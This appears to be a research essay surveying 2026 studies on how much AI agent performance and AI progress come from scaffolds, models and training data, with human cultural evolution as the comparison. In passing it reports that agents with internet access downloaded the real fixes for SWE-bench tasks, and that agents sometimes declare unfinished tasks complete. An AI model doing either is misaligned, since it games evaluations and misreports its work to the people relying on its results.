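The evidence is strongest about people's abilities at a single point in time. People with the same kind of brain differ enormously in what they can do, mostly because of what they have inherited from others. Much of that inheritance consists of skills held in people's heads rather than tools and records. Strain's men would have gained little from a Cuna canoe workshop without someone to show them how to use it. The human evidence therefore supports the importance of accumulated culture, which includes these skills as well as artifacts.

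The explanation for growth over time depends on the period. Researchers still disagree about whether population, specialisation, risk or reasoning set the pace of technology over the past 10,000 years, but none of these explanations requires a better brain. Over the past two million years, brains and culture both changed, and each probably drove changes in the other. Nobody has a sound way to separate their contributions.

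Comparing children with adults is a rough way to test how brain development affects cultural progress, since no experiment can give adults better brains and keep their culture the same. Reindl and Tennie asked 80 children between four and six years old to build towers from sticks and plasticine, in chains of ten. Each child could see the two previous towers. Towers in the same chain came to resemble each other, so the children were copying, but the towers did not get taller along the chain. They were also no taller than those of 21 children who built without an example. Chains of adults given much the same kind of help have improved paper planes and baskets. Seeing earlier towers was clearly not enough for the children to make cumulative improvements, though brain development may be only part of the reason, since adults also have more experience.

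## How much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold

Researchers can run controlled experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with human brains and culture. They keep the model fixed, change the scaffold and compare scores on the same tasks. Several groups did this in 2026 and got conflicting results. In some experiments the scaffold mattered almost as much as the model, while in others changing it made no more difference than running the same agent twice.

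### Large effects

In an early estimate from 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that some techniques applied after training improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, according to a summary by Gundlach and colleagues. The gain from LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore several courses of action, was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. Models and scaffolds have both changed so much since then that we can infer little about current agents from these figures.

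Gundlach and colleagues made a more recent estimate using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists accuracy and cost for 18 models on tests of coding, web use and scientific work. Most models ran in two scaffolds, one built for the particular test and a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so in those cases the specialised scaffold was worth about two years of progress.

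The finding that scaffolds explain more than models applies only to the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the test and the cost of a run, which together explained about 52%. Stronger models usually cost more, so accounting for cost may hide part of what the models contribute. The results also depend on the general-purpose scaffold used for comparison. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against one with no tools.

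*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with five models and three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before acting. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at 139 questions.

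The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy was 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault at the model's provider, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the gap.

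### ARC-AGI-3

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives one model's scores and total costs in two scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and agents score higher the fewer moves they need compared with people.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold ($ thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousands) |
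|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher with reasoning turned off than the standard scaffold did with reasoning at its maximum. It was also cheaper at every setting, so extra spending can't explain the gain.

The two scaffolds differ in what information they retain. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which shortens long histories while keeping the important information.

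OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this helps, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output text to about a sixth.

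OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. ARC Prize had kept its scaffold simple so that every company's model would face the same conditions. The 36-point gap therefore measures how much Astra loses without a kind of memory it normally has, not how much scaffolds improved over time.

The model also matters greatly on this test. Huxiu's *YC最新判断* (2026) reports that a scaffold called Prime Agent scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 but 25.7% with an OpenAI model called Terra. That gap of nearly 70 points is about twice the gap between Astra's two scaffolds.

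### Small effects on coding tasks

Most studies of established coding scaffolds find much smaller differences in success. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the command line. The agents had no internet access; in early runs that allowed it, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

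Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, which most earlier studies hadn't done. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent changed 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. These are medians over many pairs of runs.

Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks. Averaged over those four, Claude Code's success rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code begins each request with about 20 times as much text as mini-SWE-agent, so most of its extra instructions and tools seem to have added little accuracy on these tasks.

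The scaffold did make a difference for some models, but no scaffold was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not, which seems to explain part of the gap. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

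The differences in cost were often larger. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes similar results from HarnessTax, a Berkeley study of seven models in three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved success rates by only a few points but changed cost a lot.

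Two smaller studies had similar results. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each model maker's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks, mostly with two attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% intervals for the difference (maker's scaffold minus neutral) were −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the study can't rule out moderate effects in either direction.

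In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. But the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Both took a similar number of turns, so the difference came mostly from the number of tokens used per turn.

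Scaffolds count tokens in different ways, which Vats and Golev think may account for part of the gap. Arjmandi's first version overstated the neutral scaffold's costs by roughly five to eight times, because some software includes reused text in its count of input tokens and some reports it separately. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5.

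### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because some results are about cost and others are about accuracy. The hundredfold saving on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is in cost at equal accuracy, while the difference of 0 to 8 points on command-line tasks is in accuracy. Vats and Golev also found similar success rates but an enormous difference in token use.

The remaining conflict is about accuracy, and much of it depends on whether a scaffold lacks something essential or only does the same job less well. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows the difference by comparing two configurations of one scaffold. When the model could take in only about 20,000 tokens at once, the configuration that managed context more carefully solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the other solved 43. With a large context window, the two gave similar results on the same benchmark.

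Very small models depend even more on their scaffold. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five scaffolds on 18 tasks, using four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, beat the others by 0.075 to 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, although 85 of those 127 runs ended without an error.

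Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around a set of checks that stop an agent from declaring an unfinished task complete. Turning off the checks made no clear difference to the score. But removing a simple rule against repeating the same action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. A better scaffold can therefore produce a large gain for a reason its designers didn't expect.

A scaffold can score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, where scores varied by 27.4 points with the choice of scaffold and 29.4 with the choice of model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) averaged three runs for each combination, so chance alone probably doesn't explain such a wide range. But Liu and Han point out that one of its scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The variation between scaffolds may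 therefore reflect the connecting software more than the design of the scaffolds.

Averages over different kinds of task can also hide large effects. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse than the neutral one on 61 tasks from company codebases, but 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighting the two by their number of tasks gives

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2 points.

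Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. The sample of tasks was also not random, because by design it included every task on which the two makers' agents had disagreed.

Averaging over models can hide how much the scaffold matters for a particular model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow banking rules, using five scaffolds and four models. Averaged across the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. For one model, scores ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the scaffold, while another showed no detectable difference.

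Small samples make it hard to tell any of these effects from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 26.7-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-4o, but on 15 tasks that is a difference of only four tasks. When the researchers reran another model with its scaffold unchanged, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

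Chance also makes it hard to tell whether different scaffolds help a model solve different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and Claude Code, but the results differed on 12 of 39 tasks. The two scaffolds led the model to work differently. For example, it looked at images in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent but only 3% in Claude Code. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that the scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves more than the model does. But Liu and Han looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably won and found none. On coding tasks, at least, apparent specialisation may often disappear in a second run.

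The result also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three strong open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, models explained 2.7% and scaffolds 0.3%. The model share is small partly because the three models were similarly capable. Adding a much weaker model would raise it, and adding a scaffold that didn't let the model run commands or change files would raise the scaffold share. Such percentages apply only to the agents compared and don't measure how much models or scaffolds matter in general.

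Finally, some scaffolds may work better because they make the model use more computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 that make an agent stop and report difficulties or reorganise what it knows. Within each setup, the scaffolds with higher scores also used more computation. This doesn't prove that the extra computation raised the scores, since an agent that reaches more levels also needs more computation to play them.

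These results suggest that an agent needs a working scaffold, but that the choice between good scaffolds usually matters much less for accuracy. Large gaps tend to appear when one scaffold lacks memory, suitable tools or a working connection, or when the model is too weak to manage without help. Established coding scaffolds all provide the basics and differ mostly in cost.

### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

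If models increasingly do what scaffolds once did for them, the difference between good and basic scaffolds should shrink. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) tested this with results from the business-software company Ramp, which had run 13 models on coding tasks, both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm compared how much worse each model did in the generic scaffold with its score on a general index of model ability.

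More capable models lost less. Ability accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses (R² = 0.304), and a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time if there were no real relationship (p = 0.051). The corresponding correlation is 0.55, but with 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

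Individual models don't follow the trend closely. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same ability scores, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points. The makers' scaffolds differed too, so a small loss might mean that a model depends little on scaffolding or that its maker's scaffold adds little.

Other evidence also suggests that scaffolds affect the performance of stronger models less. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), models with higher average scores varied less across seven scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation comes from how it is measured, because failing badly in one scaffold both lowers a model's average and raises its variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of four models in which a planning feature improved accuracy for weaker models but mainly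 saved money for stronger ones.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, can be used to track the gap across successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows how many points the maker's scaffold added.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
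| Claude Opus 4 / 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

Scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ, which explains some of the narrowing. Converting the scores to odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this. The gap still narrows after the conversion, as the maker's scaffold multiplied the odds of success by 1.57 for the first model, 1.44 for the second and 1.28 for the third. But the survey groups two Opus models in one row, and the scores come from separate reports rather than one experiment.

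Starace predicted the same trend before collecting any data, but the results contradicted it on harder questions. On easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, in order from the weakest model to the strongest. On harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. The differences in tools affect these figures too, and Starace turned reasoning off for every model, which might have made an external planner more useful than it normally is.

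Other results also go against the trend. In the earlier CORE-Bench runs, the newer model gained more from the better scaffold. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of ten models in which more capable models gained less from scaffolds on bug fixes but more on open-ended work with codebases. Their own data can't show how the gap between scaffolds changes with model size. It seemed to rise, fall or peak depending on which scaffolds and models they included, because some scores were close to zero and others close to the maximum.

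How much the scaffold contributes on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether the gain is measured in points or relative to the original score. Better memory added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 36 to Astra's, but it nearly tripled Sol's score and raised Astra's by a little over half. The two models played different sets of games, which also limits the comparison.

Both patterns may arise because training can teach a model the behaviour that a scaffold enforces but can't supply the inputs that it provides. A better model gains less from a scaffold that compensates for poor planning or repeated mistakes. It may gain more from access to past reasoning, private files or useful tools, at least until it approaches the maximum score. If this is right, scaffolds will matter less on short, familiar tasks but remain important on long ones.

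### Measuring growth instead of differences

None of these scaffold comparisons measures how much scaffolds have contributed to AI progress. Two scaffolds may perform the same today because both have adopted the same recent improvement. To measure that contribution, researchers need to compare old and new versions of scaffolds.

Two tests on coding tasks kept the model fixed and varied the version of the scaffold. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching improvement in quality. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, its score was within one task of its scores in the current version. A test this small could miss a gain of several points, but it would have shown a very large one.

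Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed gives a very different result. In the survey's figures, mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 in this minimal scaffold also scored 18 percentage points higher than 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's own scaffold. Some of the test's public solutions may have been in the newer models' training data, which would exaggerate the gain. The figures also leave out whatever agents first gained from having a command line and a loop, because mini-SWE-agent already provides both.

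Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have grown similarly fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models from earlier in 2026. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changed the scaffold as well as the model. Using Astra's scores at maximum reasoning, switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points, and the Provider Adapter added another 36. A complete account would also need Sol's score with the adapter on the same games.

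A proper experiment would test an old and a new model, each in an old and a new scaffold, as in the invented example of 30%, 45%, 60% and 85%.

1. Choose two dates, perhaps two years apart, and take a leading model and a leading scaffold from each. A scaffold that rewrites itself should stay as it was on the chosen date.
2. Write new private tasks of several kinds, including some that last long enough to need memory, and block access to published solutions.
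3. Run all four combinations several times with the same spending limit, after checking that each scaffold connects properly to the tests.
4. Add a basic loop with a command line as a third scaffold, to show how much even the old scaffold contributed.
5. Compare what the new scaffold adds to the old model with what it adds to the new one.

If scaffolds drive growth, the old model should improve greatly in the new scaffold. If models drive it, the new model should achieve most of the total gain in the old scaffold. The feedback view predicts that using the new model and new scaffold together will produce a much larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

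That extra gain is harder to measure than an ordinary difference because it is the difference between two differences. If the two differences vary independently, researchers need about twice as many tasks for the same precision. Liu and Han's figure of 445 tasks for detecting a 5-point gap would become roughly 900, which helps explain why the results of small studies on interactions conflict so much.

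If the new model had been trained in the new scaffold, its poor score in the old one might reflect unfamiliarity rather than a weakness in the old design. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

The experiment would also count everything in the weights as part of the model, including what the model learned from better datasets. So it could show how much scaffolds contributed to growth, but not how much artifacts as a whole contributed.

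## How much of the progress in training comes from better datasets

Comparing old and new scaffolds leaves out datasets, which also accumulate as developers collect, filter and share them. Training on better datasets improves a model's weights, so the gain can be counted as evidence for either the artifact view or the model view. The more of the progress in training comes from data, the more the dispute depends on whether datasets count as artifacts or as part of the model.

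### The argument that "algorithmic" progress is mostly data

Forecasters often call any progress that growth in compute can't explain "algorithmic progress." In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this name is misleading because much of the progress comes from better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers his the best argument for the importance of data. Millidge's main point is that the core training methods changed little between 2022 and 2024. Meanwhile, developers replaced mostly unfiltered web text with carefully processed text, some of it written by models and much of it aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do.

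In one example, Millidge compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. They have nearly the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The comparison suggests that better-targeted data helps, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Some of Qwen3's advantage may also be limited to the kinds of tasks that are tested. Millidge compares it to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam, and expects Llama 2 to do better on questions about things like old forum posts, which nobody tests.

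Millidge argued from experience and had no measurements, but suggested a way to get them. Researchers could train both an old and a new model design on old and new data, using the same compute each time, and see whether the new design or the new data helped more. Millidge expected the data to help more.

### Old and new data with old and new recipes

Patel and Han later ran a small test of this kind, using public training recipes and datasets typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which cover model design and training method but not data, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones, such as UltraFineWeb, started from much larger collections of web pages and used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

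Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and datasets with different amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different kinds of text. They repeated some runs to reduce the effect of chance.

Researchers convert scores into compute efficiency gains by plotting score against training compute for each combination and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. With the 12.0-fold gain from newer data, a model that needed 10¹⁹ operations with the 2019 data would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ with the 2025 data. The 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes would reduce the same 10¹⁹ operations to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸.

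Better data contributed roughly two-thirds of the progress, measured by how many times data and recipes each halved the compute needed. Data cut the compute by a factor of 12.0, or about 3.6 halvings (log₂ 12.0), and recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.9 halvings (log₂ 3.7). Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes, but counting halvings is fairer because efficiency gains multiply.

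The two kinds of improvement seemed mostly independent. Patel and Han fitted a simple model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points, whatever it is combined with. The model explained 88% of the variance in scores, but a high percentage doesn't rule out a strong interaction. The same kind of model would explain 69% of the variance in the logic-puzzle experiment by Fichte and colleagues, where a newer computer and a newer program helped a great deal together but hardly at all separately. Even if gains add up in points, they may not multiply when measured in compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the true combined gain could be much smaller.

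The biggest limitation is the experiment's small scale. GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

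Dataset size probably matters more at larger scales. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. With 10¹⁹ operations, this means training a model with roughly 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply. The 12.0-fold gain therefore comes mostly from better text rather than more of it. Training a current leading model would use up OpenWebText almost immediately.

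Small experiments also underestimate the value of better recipes. According to Patel and Han, better recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they keep those runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or slowing down severely. Experiments too small to have these problems show little of the benefit of solving them.

The choice of benchmarks may also inflate the measured contribution of data. Recent filters tend to select educational text, which prepares models well for multiple-choice questions about facts and reasoning. The experiment also covers only pretraining. If Don't Worry About the Vase is right that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training, the experiment did not measure the main source of that progress.

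### One new design and a lot more compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* appears to attribute much more of the progress to algorithms. It tries to explain an estimate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers changed individual parts of a small transformer and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

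Much larger gains appear only when the researchers extrapolate to bigger training runs. They found that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for a transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM would need compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute (C) as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase. Extrapolated to 2023, the gains are 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold.

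These numbers are uncertain because changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured loss at small scale. The idea that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, since it did grow within the range that the researchers tested.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how measured algorithmic progress can rise without any new innovations. Suppose researchers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then made no other changes to their algorithms. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM became ten times larger as training runs grew, a study of efficiency would report tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018.

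The size of this effect depends on what researchers compare new methods with. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, they compare new methods with recent ones at similar scales and count only a little of the growing advantage as new progress. The problem is much worse for studies that use one old design as the baseline for a decade.

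### Why loss says little about data quality

The reconstructed 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000-fold. This 6.5-fold difference is not an upper limit on the contribution of better data, because both figures are based on loss and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes no experiments with different datasets.

A model's loss depends partly on how closely the test text resembles its training data. A model trained on textbooks and worked problems might answer more science questions correctly than one trained on web pages, but predict random web pages less well. Comparing datasets by loss on web pages could therefore rank the better dataset lower.

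Estimates of training efficiency can depend heavily on the text used for testing. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, estimates that the company's method can match DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, with 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematics problems. Magic doesn't report how much of this advantage comes from data.

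*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that compared datasets directly on benchmark tasks, using between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, well above Patel and Han's largest budget. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but Li and colleagues reported a tenfold gain for their new dataset. So large gains from data aren't limited to the tiniest models. They also seem to have come more from better ways of selecting text than from a gradual build-up of web pages.

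### How fast software improves each year

Researchers who estimate yearly progress usually combine data and algorithms into one number, often called software progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability score is

score = k ln(compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, the models shared the same algorithms and data and differed mainly in compute. The average value of k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, developers would need to multiply it by

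e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. However, the three families gave very different values of k, and the possible yearly gain ranges from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

Ho's later essay for Epoch AI compares this estimate with several others. Their central values run from about threefold to 20-fold a year, with very wide margins of error. The margins are wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and partly because companies with more compute may also have better algorithms and data, which makes the contributions hard to separate. Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

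Even Ho finds the central estimate of tenfold progress a year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough for that. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both help explain the gap, but isn't sure they explain all of it. For recent improvements that came without much growth in training compute, Ho thinks data is the better explanation, because scale can't easily account for them.

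Patel and Han's experiment implies much slower progress than Ho's estimate. Spread over six years, a 12.0-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year and a 3.7-fold gain is about 1.2-fold. Even if the two gains multiply fully, the total is 1.9-fold a year, just below the bottom of Ho's range. Private data, later stages of training and effects that appear only at larger scales could make up the difference, or Ho's estimate could be too high.

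Another rough comparison gives data a smaller share. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat, a recent small model, matched its benchmark performance for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the hardware better, and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, data would account for 45% of the progress, measured in halvings of cost. The split is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, though the factors do multiply to about the measured total.

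### Where more data will come from

If better data has driven much of the progress, running out of it could slow progress. *RePro* (2025) and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cite forecasts that larger training runs will need more human-written text than the public internet can provide. Patel and Han point out that filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. They have no particular reason to expect progress to stall, but they didn't test whether synthetic data can extend the supply.

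One way to make synthetic data is to rewrite existing text. *RePro* trains a model to turn low-quality web pages into more useful text without changing what they mean. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* describes a similar method that repeatedly generates new training text from the same sources and rewards the generator for text that helps the model in training. Both methods stay close to real sources because careless use of synthetic data can cause model collapse, in which each new model learns from the previous one's output, gradually losing rare knowledge and performing worse.

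Synthetic data can also make progress look faster than it is. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, whose outputs DistilBERT was trained on.

Developers also pay people to create data. According to Ho, Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and its competitor Scale AI was probably about as large. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments. These sums are good evidence that companies expect data to improve their models, but they don't show how much it does.

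Millidge compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which specialists tried to encode their knowledge as rules. Specialists now write examples and explain their reasoning, and models learn from both. People still supply much of the knowledge, but this approach has succeeded where Cyc failed partly because they no longer have to work out how a program should store and use it.

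Models are taking over parts of this work. A trained classifier chose the text in UltraFineWeb, and other models rewrite web pages or generate practice problems. Some of the gain from newer datasets therefore came from earlier models, as the feedback view predicts. Patel and Han also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data by training models on different datasets and seeing which performs best.

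### Two ways to count datasets

The balance between artifacts and models depends on whether datasets count as artifacts or as part of models, and on whether growth in training compute is included. The table shows four ways to divide progress, measured in halvings of the compute needed or doublings of the compute used. The last two rows assume that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, a figure from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

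| What is included | Datasets | Other software | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's gains | 66% | 34% | Left out |
| The rough split for nanochat | 45% | 55% | Left out |
| Patel and Han's gains, plus compute growth | 20% | 11% | 69% |
| Tenfold software progress a year, plus compute growth | 41% | 21% | 38% |

The last row assumes that data makes up the same share of software progress as in Patel and Han's experiment. Nobody has tested this for leading models, so the last two rows show only how the answer could change. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives compute an even larger role. In its data, the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed only about 7.5- to 11-fold, depending on the analysis.

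If datasets count as artifacts and everything else counts as model improvement, artifacts get between 20% and 66% of the credit. Their share is more than half in only one row, which leaves out compute.

If datasets count as model improvement, the artifact share is 0% in every row of the table, because every gain ends up in the weights. If datasets and training code both count as artifacts, the share is 100% in the first two rows. The artifact share of Patel and Han's gains can therefore be 0%, 66% or 100%, depending only on what counts as an artifact.

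At the scale of Patel and Han's experiment, a developer with the 2025 recipe but only the 2019 dataset would need roughly 12 times as much compute to match a developer with the 2025 versions of both, assuming the gain from data is similar for every recipe. Better datasets were therefore very important to growth, however we label them, but a frozen model benefits from a better dataset only if it can look up information in it while working.

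## Whether AI systems can accumulate useful artifacts without retraining

Besides looking up stored information, an agent built on a frozen model can save programs that worked, write instructions for its later sessions, or rewrite the scaffold that runs it. If each saved improvement made the next one easier, the agent's abilities could keep growing without further training, much as human abilities have grown by building on earlier inventions.

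A rising score doesn't prove that this is happening. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%,

although the agent has learned nothing. A fair test therefore needs a comparison agent with the same number of attempts and no stored artifacts. It also needs new tasks, since notes about old tasks may contain little more than their answers.

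### Skill libraries and written skills

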